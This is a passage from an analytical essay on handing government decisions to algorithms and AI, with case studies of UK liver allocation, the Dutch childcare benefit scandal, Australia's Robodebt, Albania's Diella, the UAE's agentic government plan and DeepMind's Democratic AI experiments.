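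The reviewers also proposed taking quality of life into account. One patient, who received a liver at 39, had waited over three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting years of life for their quality can give disabled people lower priority. This concern applies to predictions of quality of life after a transplant. Counting a patient's suffering during the wait would instead raise that patient's priority, but doctors lack a well-tested way to measure it.

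In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe was one of the researchers who had exposed the cancer anomaly. Ten years after the patient group's warning, the redesign had still not been put into practice.

### Was clinical discretion easier to understand?

Under the old system, a patient could at least ask the people who made the decision about it. The UKELD formula was short enough for a doctor to explain, and a consultant who learned something the blood tests had missed could act on it. In Vredenburgh's terms, the patient had a better chance of representing her own interests.

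Under the old process, a patient could probably learn little about why someone else had come first, and even less about how she would have fared at another centre. No one could test the doctors on invented patients, as researchers later tested the score. If younger patients waited longer because doctors shared a habit of judgement, it would have been hard to tell that habit from sound medical reasoning. Although a single decision was easier to question, the overall pattern was harder to see, and the process may have seemed clear partly because patients knew the doctor who made the choice.

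Both methods are still in use, because centres choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its members, since doctors can give these livers to patients who rank low on the national score. It wants centres to keep that discretion until a new system has been shown not to disadvantage any group unfairly.

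## Welfare debts in the Netherlands and Australia

Welfare agencies pay benefits to very large numbers of people, often based on estimates or self-reported income, so some payments are wrong. Staff can't examine every claim, and if they check only a few, they miss most of the errors. The Dutch and Australian governments both used software to find more of them, and both demanded money from people who did not owe it.

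### Three causes of the Dutch affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reports that the authority falsely accused 26,000 families of fraud between 2005 and 2019. The algorithm that commentators often blame only helped to choose whom to investigate. The law determined how much a family would lose, and officials could have stopped a mistaken case before it did any damage.

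The authority used a risk-classification model to score applications, so that staff could examine the ones that seemed most likely to be wrong. According to IamExpat, dual nationality and foreign origin improperly served as risk indicators. Suppose 5% of both Dutch and foreign families make a small error, and staff check 100 of 1,000 Dutch families and 400 of 1,000 foreign ones. They will find five errors in the first group and 20 in the second. If the model learns from these results without allowing for the number of checks, it will treat foreign families as four times as likely to make an error.

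Dutch tax officials and courts read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. For example, a mother who received €12,000 and could not show that she had paid the last €200 of her own share would have to repay the full €12,000, where a proportionate rule might have reclaimed only €200. If officials found the same fault in five successive years, she would owe €60,000. Poorer families received higher benefits, so they faced larger debts, and they had already spent the money on childcare. In March 2020 a committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that the ordinary enforcement of these rules had put many parents in serious and sometimes lasting financial trouble.

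A court case in The Hague shows how such debts grew. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother over eight benefit years, and that only part of this was justified. The authority also deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare benefits and seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. The court held the State liable to her three children as well, because the State could have foreseen the harm to the whole family.

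Officials could have investigated the reasons for a risk score or a missing receipt, but often they did not. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament, lists five criteria for deciding whether officials treated a parent with bias. The criteria are whether they stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case, demanded too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for information that was plainly missing, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. In one case, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to all its customers as a group, which did not require a model. During a debate, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, cited a report that officials had labelled parents as acting with "intent or gross negligence" in order to clear a backlog.

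A model that ignored nationality would have picked out different families, but each of them could still have lost a year's benefit over a sum of €200. If the law had been proportionate, a biased model would still have caused more foreign families to be investigated, but fewer of them would have lost their homes. Officials could have closed many cases before anyone had to repay anything if they had asked for the missing receipt. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the report of the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry, concluded that a fraud hunt had got out of control and violated basic principles of the rule of law, as Nextens, a publisher for tax professionals, reported at the time.

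### Counting and compensating the parents

When that report appeared in December 2020, the authority knew of about 9,000 victims. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation, counts 43,753 recognised parents out of 69,577 applicants at the end of 2025. This is higher than the figures usually given in the press. It does not show how many people the algorithm harmed, because none of the five criteria for bias depends on whether a model had flagged the parent.

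By the end of 2025 the ministry had assessed nearly all the applicants. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. Each parent has a personal case handler, who explains what happened in every benefit year and why the State was at fault, but this explanation comes years after parents needed it. About 14,740 parents, a third of those recognised, had failed an initial quick check and were recognised only after careful review.

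Compensation for further losses, such as a home or a job, is much less advanced. The ministry had received more than 20,000 claims by June 2026 and expects about 26,000. Rijksoverheid's government announcement *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that 3,300 parents had received such compensation by March. Four in five claimants choose to tell their story to an independent foundation rather than use the ministry's faster online service. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. At 300 a month, the roughly 7,250 claims it had in July would take two years even if no more arrived.

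In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 compensated parents as victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*. NRC relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, called the account incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute concerns parents who supposedly never answered the authority's letters. Palmen says the records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent responded. Only reassessing everyone could settle the matter, and she has ruled that out because it would distress parents and delay the work.

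The compensation scheme gives most weight to the parent's own account, so when records are missing, the State bears much of the risk of a mistake and may pay some people too much. But parents who ask for an individual calculation of unusually large losses must make a plausible case for the amount and for its connection to the affair.

### How averaging created debts in Australia

The Australian scheme, popularly called Robodebt, began in 2015 as a budget measure. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry established in 2022, it sought to recover supposed overpayments dating back to the financial year 2010–11. Field notes in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that using algorithms to check welfare payments was not new. But Robodebt relied heavily on income averaging, which could turn a mismatch between two sets of records directly into a debt.

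The amount of benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, whereas the tax data gave income for the whole year. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. For a fortnightly income y between A$150 and A$1,350, the benefit is then

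B(y) = 600 − 0.5 × (y − 150).

Mia works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns A$2,000 in each, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and receives the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she has no income. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| While Mia is on benefit | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
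| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,275 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,800 | A$7,800 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

Mia followed every rule but appears to owe A$5,525, because averaging moved half of her wages into the months when she had none. If she had earned the same amount every fortnight, the average would have been correct. The method therefore works worst for casual and seasonal workers and people who move in and out of jobs. These people are also likely to need benefits for part of a year.

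Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Tom receives the full benefit all year but earns A$300 in every second fortnight without reporting it. He should have received A$525 in each of those 13 fortnights, A$75 less than he was paid, so he owes 13 × 75 = A$975. But his income averages only A$150 a fortnight, which is low enough for the full benefit, so the software finds no debt.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a broader figure of more than 500,000 victims but does not break it down.

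### A simple rule that people could not contest

Robodebt used only division, multiplication and subtraction, so anyone who could follow Mia's table could see what was wrong with the method. Mia's main problem was having to prove the calculation wrong, rather than opacity in Danaher's sense.

Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it. Robodebt reversed this burden by treating the average as sufficient proof unless the recipient could show what she had earned each fortnight. Mia might need payslips from five years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, see the same reversal in the Dutch affair. They argue that it does most harm to people with little time, money, legal help or command of the language.

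The burden of proof determines who loses money when evidence is missing. Suppose 100 people receive debt notices, 60 of them owe nothing, and half of each group no longer has payslips. If recipients must disprove the debt, 30 people must pay money they don't owe. If the agency must prove the debt and can't get the records elsewhere, those 30 pay nothing, but 20 people who do owe money don't repay it. A government can try to reduce both kinds of error by asking employers for records, but that takes staff time. Under Robodebt, the agency left this work to recipients, who were often less able to do it.

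Some recipients appealed successfully. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt while the software kept using the same method on everyone else. Contestability therefore has to include a way for repeated successful appeals to change the rule.

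The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme's averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, Holmes also accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme was illegal, and recommended that the authorities investigate some individuals. The government had already settled a class action in 2020, agreeing to refund payments, cancel debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

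In the American state of Arkansas, by contrast, the people affected could not easily tell what to dispute. Nurses had assessed how much help disabled people needed at home, until the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that in Arkansas and Idaho, which made a similar change, people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia or multiple sclerosis lost 20% to 50% of their care. They add that nobody in Arkansas, including the system's creators, could fully explain how it worked, and that courts eventually stopped its use. Their article argues against handing government decisions to AI, so it is not a neutral account of the litigation. But if it is right, a patient in Arkansas did not even know which answer in his assessment had reduced his care, whereas Mia knew which figure was wrong and needed evidence to correct it.

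### Do these cases condemn delegation?

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh treat all three cases as warnings against delegation itself, partly because a faulty system can harm thousands of people before anyone notices. They also want human judgement to remain the basis of a government's duty of care.

Defenders of delegation can reply that the governments would have done wrong without any software. An official with a calculator would have given Mia the same false debt, and averaging would have been just as unlawful. Dutch officials could demand repayment of a year's benefit over a small error, or ignore a parent's explanation, without an algorithm. Neither government gave up public understanding in return for more accurate decisions, since Robodebt's decisions were inaccurate and the Dutch model relied on discriminatory indicators. The cases therefore provide little evidence about a system that does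 decide better than the people it replaces.

This reply is convincing about the faults in the rules, but it underestimates what automation added. An official with a calculator could not easily have produced hundreds of thousands of debts, and might have realised the method was faulty after speaking to a few people like Mia. The lack of checks also made Robodebt more attractive, because if staff had needed to obtain payslips before sending each notice, the scheme would have issued far fewer notices and saved less money. So its defenders can't dismiss the lack of checks as an administrative accident unrelated to the software.

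A more limited form of delegation would have kept much of the benefit. Software could compare annual tax data with reported income and list the mismatches, but the agency would have to establish what the person earned in each fortnight before deciding whether to demand repayment. In Mia's case, her former employer's records would have shown that her wages stopped before her benefit began. Neither country's record shows whether such a scheme would recover enough money to pay for the extra staff.

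It would also depend on institutions that correct themselves, which the Netherlands does not yet fully have. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024) reported that a second parliamentary inquiry feared a similar scandal could happen again unless the government dealt with systemic problems. A state commission has since developed a test for discrimination in public bodies. IamExpat reports that the interior minister has kept the test voluntary, although the national coordinator against discrimination and racism called for it to be compulsory.

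## AI in government: Albania and the United Arab Emirates

The Dutch and Australian governments used software to check on citizens. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has promised to use it against corrupt officials by taking away their control over public contracts. The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) instead wants AI to speed up an administration that is already well funded.

### Corruption in Albanian procurement

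When a state buys a road or a computer system, officials describe what it needs, decide which companies may bid, set a maximum price and choose a winner. A corrupt official can sell an advantage at any step. In October 2026 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, accused the former deputy prime minister Belinda Balluku of violating equal treatment in nine tenders, among other offences. Albeu's *SPAK closes investigation into Belinda Balluku, files five criminal charges!* (2026) cites estimates that the nine tenders together were worth about €1.2 billion. Prosecutors also suspect that she received a holiday property worth €145,000 from a company that had won a tender, though all of these claims are still accusations.

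Corruption also stands in the way of Albania's plan to join the EU by 2030. The European Commission's 2025 assessment found abuse of public resources and uneven competition, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*

### Diella's promised and actual work

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a cabinet that included a software system, Diella, as minister for procurement. Rama promised that Diella, whose name means "sun", would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that the government gave no details about human oversight or the risk of manipulation. Later that month Diella's avatar, in traditional dress, delivered a speech to parliament from a screen while members shouted.

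The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional, and the avatar's speech conceded that Diella has no citizenship. The president's decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella. In practice, Diella is therefore the prime minister's project with a minister's title. It is unclear whether any court has ruled on that title.

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which manages much of the state's information technology, built Diella with support from Microsoft and technology from OpenAI. Enio Kaso, the agency's director of AI, described Diella's history in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025). Diella began in late 2023 as an assistant on e-Albania, a portal offering more than 1,200 public services. Since April 2025 it has also issued documents such as family certificates on request, within seconds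 and under a digital seal.

Kaso said AKSHI planned to have AI draft tender specifications, evaluate the eligibility criteria for bidders, and estimate a maximum price from past contracts and from tax and customs data. A person would accept or reject each suggestion and remain responsible for it. This would delegate much less to AI than having Diella award the contracts, as Rama promised.

Even this weaker form does not seem to have been used in a real tender by late November 2026. In March Rama called AI procurement a goal for 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). He later said experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had raised no objections, and the government was ready to start building the system, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. On 17 November the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing,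 in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* says the work of setting it up is only beginning. In a video for the occasion, covered in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), the avatar listed 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents but no tenders.

Independent experts have therefore had no tendering record to assess. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist quoted in Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, called Diella "just a chatbot" and complained that the public doesn't know what data it uses or who maintains it.

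### The investigation into Diella's builders

SPAK has meanwhile been investigating AKSHI's own tenders. Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026) counts 19 of them, with a combined budget of about €59 million. On 20 April 2026 a special court ordered the seizure of about 52 assets worth some €40 million, according to Telegrafi's *SPAK sekuestron rreth 52 prona dhe llogari bankare* (2026).

Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy of helping to favour certain companies through unlawful criteria, as reported in Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Prosecutors also accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, of intimidating other bidders into withdrawing their appeals. Police arrested Agasi in August after months of searching, and he denies the charges. In September a court placed the head of Albania's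 intelligence service under house arrest on suspicion of supporting an offender and disclosing secrets. None of these allegations has been proven.

Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. The reported charges are narrower and concern how the agency bought things. A government can sincerely want honest software and still entrust it to a compromised agency. But the rigging methods described in the charges would work just as well if software chose the winner of a tender.

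### Whether software can be bribed

The argument for Diella is that software has no bank account, no relatives in business and no career to protect. If it evaluates the bids, a company has nobody to bribe at that step. Software can also apply the same test to every bidder, and an auditor can check that it did.

Critics reply that influence moves to whoever sets the criteria, supplies the data or controls the software. Suppose two companies bid for a computer system. Company A asks for €8 million and receives 70 points out of 100 for quality, while company B asks for €10 million and receives 95. If price carries a weight w between 0 and 1, a common way to score each bid is

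score = w × 100 × (lowest price ÷ price) + (1 − w) × quality.

If price has a weight of 0.7, A wins by 91 points to 84.5, but if the weight is 0.4, B wins by 89 to 82. B wins whenever the weight is below about 0.56, so an official who wants B to win needs only to influence the weight before the tender opens. The software will then calculate the scores without bias, and the state will pay €2 million more. Sometimes the better system is worth the extra money, so a corrupt choice of weight is hard to distinguish from an honest one.

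Corruption could also enter through the data. If earlier tenders were rigged and the state habitually paid €10 million for systems worth €8 million, a price ceiling estimated from those contracts will allow the inflated price. Under the November plan, Diella would also hold a virtual file on every business, so companies would no longer have to gather documents for each bid. This would save honest companies time, but anyone able to alter a file could disqualify a competitor by removing a tax certificate. Software also can't choose a cheaper bid that a company withdrew after a threat, or detect that the winner delivered inferior equipment unless somebody inspects it.

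The critics are right that influence moves, but moving it can still be useful. Officials could publish a standard weight for each type of purchase before anyone knows who will bid, which would make an exception for one tender easy to notice. Fewer people would be able to sell favours, but each of them would be worth much more to a briber. The AKSHI tenders under investigation had an average budget of about €3 million, and a person who controls the template for all tenders could influence thousands of such contracts at once.

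Companies can still bribe an official who has the power to reject Diella's suggestions, but removing that power would leave nobody able to stop a mistake. One way to reduce the problem is to require officials to publish their reasons whenever they reject a suggestion, so that other bidders and prosecutors can see who overruled the software and who benefited.

In November, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to focus on a range of procurement processes, and promised that bidders could check "every single page" by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. Such checks would show a losing company whether the software scored it correctly, but the company could judge whether the criteria were fair only if the government also published who wrote them and why. A second system would help if a separate team built it and it used separate data. Otherwise, both systems could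 make the same error.

### How to tell whether corruption has fallen

Rama cites favourable figures for procurement without AI. In Telegrafi's *Rama*, he says that 23.3% of Albanian contracts had only one bidder, compared with an EU average of 32.3%, and that tenders attracted an average of 3.7 bidders, compared with 3.2. He also points to a rise in the number of winning companies relative to the number of tenders. These figures can serve as a baseline, but a poor one, because a tender with four bidders is still rigged if three are working with the fourth, and one owner can register several winning companies.

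Prices would be better evidence. An auditor could compare what Albania pays for standard goods, such as fuel or laptops, with market prices before and after the change. Because road projects differ, engineers could instead inspect a random sample of them to see whether the state received what it paid for and how much the price rose after the contract was awarded. Confidential surveys could ask bidders whether anyone had demanded a bribe. Convictions alone would be hard to interpret, because more of them could mean either more corruption or better prosecutors.

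Even a clear improvement might not be due to AI. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the government is also moving tenders from ministries to a central purchasing body, which UNOPS, a United Nations agency, has agreed to support for six months. Separating the two effects would require some centralised tenders to use AI before others do. Suppose prices in both groups start at 120% of the market price, then fall to 112% in tenders that are only centralised and to 105% in those that also use AI. AI could then account for at most seven of the 15 points, and only if the two groups bought similar things.

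### The UAE's plan for agentic government

The UAE announced its plan on 23 April 2026. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM, describes a plan to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, said these systems could act without human intervention and would become the government's "executive partner".

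The announcement includes some safeguards. Ministries will introduce the systems in phases, with continuous assessment of their performance and impact, and the government will train its staff. The cabinet also approved rules on data quality, privacy and security. In August the official leading the work on strategy summarised the principle as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). None of these measures gives an affected person a way to challenge a decision, though existing appeal procedures may still apply.

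So far, most of the work has been preparation. Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление* reports that the completed first phase consisted of training staff, assessing services and choosing priorities. In November the cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their systems. A public assistant called Mira will follow in March 2027. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that Mira will first handle work permits, passports, health care and education.

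In September, the UAE government also introduced the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation and send recommendations to ministers, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Ministers still decide, but if they usually follow the recommendations, the country will have delegated some of its rule-making to AI, as well as paperwork.

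It is unclear what reaching 50% would mean. The April announcement promised autonomous decision-making, but the November strategy, as given in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), refers to models "supported by" agentic AI. Mohamed Roushdy, a finance executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, considers 50% achievable if it includes services where AI only assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thinks trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

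In the strategy, the government also promises to improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%. The target makes sense if it means removing 90% of errors, so that an office that now gets 20% of cases wrong would get 2% wrong. It can't mean a 90% increase in correct decisions, because the same office would then have to decide 152% of cases correctly. To test whether errors have fallen by 90%, the government would have to publish how many it makes now.

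### Speed as a measure of success

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call this plan reckless and wrote their article on welfare algorithms in response to it. They object particularly to judging ministries by how fast they adopt AI, which they call "a vendor's metric". WAM's announcement does list speed among the criteria for assessing ministers, so a minister who delays a system to investigate wrongful refusals may look worse than one who launches it on time.

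They also argue that agentic systems make errors harder to trace, because each step builds on the last. If an agent handles a residence permit application in six steps, each with an independent 3% chance of error, about one application in six will contain a mistake. Contrary to their claim, the cause need not be lost, because each step can leave a record. But somebody must have the time and authority to read it. In one of their hypothetical cases, a migrant worker loses his legal status because the software can't read his employer's paperwork. Sending him from one automated service to another wouldn't help him.

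Small error rates would also affect many people. The National reports that government bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in the past year. If agents handled half of them and got one in a thousand wrong, they would make about 154,000 mistakes a year. Most might be trivial, and human clerks might make more. The authorities report 92% satisfaction with priority services, which suggests that the UAE, unlike Albania, isn't trying to fix a failing institution. The main gain would be time, which may be reason enough to use agents for routine passport renewals.

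Ramos and Stojmenova Duh base their warning on cases from the Netherlands, Australia and the United States, not on harm in the UAE. In those countries, courts, journalists or public inquiries eventually exposed the systems' faults. An equally bad system might last longer in a state where such institutions have less freedom to oppose the government.

### Where citizens had little control before

No election can remove the UAE's government. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the president, and a partly elected council has only an advisory role. Most residents are foreigners who can't vote. A Nepali cleaner who renews her work permit has no say over the rules now, so she wouldn't lose any if software processed her application. She might benefit, because Mira is supposed to let people use their own language, and software might spare her a clerk who treats her with contempt. In this respect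 she resembles the asylum seekers whom Switzerland distributes by quota.

Mari-Liis Jakobson draws a similar contrast in *Will AI turn voters into livestock?* She writes that AI suits technocratic government and would probably make "a fairly effective authoritarian ruler", but argues that democracy rests on people's right to decide what kind of society they want, even if they do so slowly and inconsistently. This suggests that citizens of a democracy lose more through delegation, because they have more control to begin with.

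But officials whom citizens did not choose can also protect them, by refusing an order, delaying it or leaking it. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, an East German officer at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate to a growing crowd after his superiors gave him no clear instructions. East Germans had no free elections, but that night they benefited from the judgement of an official whom the crowd could persuade, as it could not have persuaded a gate programmed to stay closed.

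The number of officials also matters. Suppose an unjust order needs the cooperation of 100 people, each with a 2% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If software reduces the number of people to five, the chance rises to about 90%. Real officials influence one another, however, and a frightened staff may include no one willing to refuse. A ruler can also replace someone who refuses, and a leak achieves little without a free press. The need for many officials therefore offers the least protection under the harshest governments, though it may matter most when such a government begins to lose control.

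The UAE says it intends to keep its officials. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the project, has said that AI liberates people and does not replace them. WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) reports a plan to train 80,000 federal employees who would together do the work of 800,000. At that ratio, an official who used to read 30 files would supervise the handling of 300 and would be less likely to notice an unjust one. Al Gergawi compared an agent to a colleague who performs tasks "exactly the way you want them done". This is useful in a permit office, but an official asked to punish a critic should be less willing to comply. The plan also covers internal audit, where staff might otherwise discover wrongdoing, and links promotion to AI training.

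Delegation can also make it harder to hold people responsible after a change of government. Former officials can testify about who gave an order, and courts can try those who carried it out. Software can leave a more complete record than human memory, but that record helps only if it survives and investigators can obtain it. Citizens could therefore lose evidence and witnesses that a future democracy would need, as well as the control they have today.

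Albania shows the difficulty with preserving officials' discretion, which lets conscientious officials refuse unjust orders but also lets corrupt ones sell contracts. Albanians have more ways to respond, since they can vote Rama out and SPAK can prosecute his former deputy. So far, these human institutions, not Diella, have acted against suspected corruption in procurement.

Governments could let software score bids under published rules or approve straightforward work permits, but require a named official to sign any decision to cancel a permit, stop a benefit or detain someone. That official would need enough time to examine the case and protection from dismissal for refusing to sign. A court or auditor outside the ministry's control could keep the records. Albania could require these safeguards by law and has prosecutors who might enforce them. In the UAE, the safeguards would depend on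 the same rulers whose orders they were meant to check.

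## Rules for sharing designed by AI

Albania and the UAE want AI to apply rules and to help officials write them. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind went further in laboratory experiments by letting a system invent a rule for sharing money. They then asked people who had played under this rule whether they preferred it to rules devised by humans. The players may not cooperate and may disagree about what is fair, so the experiments reproduce on a small scale two of the failures described earlier.

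### Why people hold back

Suppose four people receive 10 coins each. They can keep the coins or put them into a common pot, which the organisers increase by 60% and divide equally. If everyone contributes everything, the 40 coins become 64 and each person receives 16. But each contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, of which the contributor gets back only 0.4. Someone who keeps her 10 coins while the others contribute all of theirs ends up with 22, and the others have 12 each. If everyone keeps their coins, each person ends up with 10.

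Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used the same multiplier, but in most games they gave one player 10 coins a round and the other three as few as 2. They compared three human-designed rules for dividing the pot, each associated with a political theory. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 times what each player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays each player according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, so giving 4 out of 4 counts as much as 10 out of 10.

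The table shows what players have after one round if the rich player starts with 10 coins and the others start with 4 each and contribute everything.

| Rule | Rich player gives 10 | Rich player gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Rich 8.8, others 8.8 | Rich 14.8, others 4.8 |
| Libertarian | Rich 16, others 6.4 | Rich 10, others 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Rich 8.8, others 8.8 | Rich 10, others 6.4 |

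Only the libertarian rule gives the rich player a reason to contribute, and it leaves him two and a half times as rich as the others. Under the other two rules he does better by keeping everything, which leaves the others with less.

Real players behaved roughly in line with the table. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over the ten rounds under equal sharing, while the rich player's contributions rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the rich player gave less when the others were worse off.

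### Learning a rule from votes

Training an AI system on live games would have taken too long and cost too much, so Koster and colleagues first built virtual players. These were neural networks that learned from earlier games to predict how many coins a person would contribute next. The virtual players also voted. If d is the difference between a player's total payouts under rules A and B, measured in multiples of the coins that player receives each round, the chance of a vote for A is

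p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d)).

A player who receives one round's coins more under A therefore votes for it with a probability of about 80%.

The researchers then trained another neural network to divide the pot. They trained it only to win as many votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten every other mixture of the three human rules in simulated contests, and gave it no theory of fairness. Training adjusted the network's rule 10,000 times, each time after 2,048 simulated votes, or about 20 million in all.

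The AI's rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, with an added penalty. It paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It therefore favoured poorer players who gave what they could, and penalised free riders whether they were rich or poor.

### How people voted

In all, 4,776 people from the UK and the US took part in the first three experiments. To test the learned rule, groups of four played ten rounds under it and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for money. The learned rule won 66% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. (The paper gives 2,508 participants for this experiment but counts 3,260 votes, and the larger number fits the overall total.)

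The learned rule won most narrowly against the liberal egalitarian rule, which political philosophers had already described and which was the strongest human rule. The result depended on how many coins players started with. When everyone began with 10 coins, the learned rule won 64.5% of the votes. In the most unequal groups, where the poorer players began with only 2 or 4 coins each, it won 47.4%, which was not reliably different from a tie.

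Koster and colleagues also compared the system with human referees. They trained 61 former players to divide the pot and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the learned rule. The referees responded less than the rule did to what people contributed, and gave poorer players too little for their generosity. The referees had only about an hour's training, while the system had 20 million simulated votes, though the researchers reply that the referees also had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. Players didn't know whether a person or a machine was dividing the pot, and Koster and colleagues accept that players might have preferred the person if they had known.

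### What a majority vote leaves out

A system trained to win a majority of votes may learn to neglect the minority. Koster and colleagues recognise this danger, the "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players are the majority. For wider use, they suggest changing the system's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do.

One experiment shows that neglecting a minority can fail when everyone depends on what that minority contributes. The researchers trained a second system on virtual players who maximised their earnings, instead of players who imitated people. In unequal groups, it learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. When real people played, the rich players quickly stopped contributing and everyone lost. Of the participants, 57% preferred the rule trained on imitations of human behaviour.

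The majority needed the rich player's coins, so he could withhold them if a rule neglected his interests. Many minorities have no such power. If a town cut support for its few severely disabled residents to lower everyone else's taxes, those residents would have nothing to withhold. The voting formula wouldn't protect them either. Someone who loses three rounds' worth of coins under a rule already has less than a 2% chance of voting for it, so a loss ten times larger would barely reduce the system's votes.

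Koster and colleagues argue that a democratic objective spares AI researchers from choosing an objective themselves. But somebody still has to decide who votes, how to combine the votes and which minorities to protect. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by members of the same group, acknowledges this and adds that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leaders. Tacchetti and colleagues hope that language models will help people reach agreement through discussion. Other researchers have tested this approach with AI-drafted group statements.

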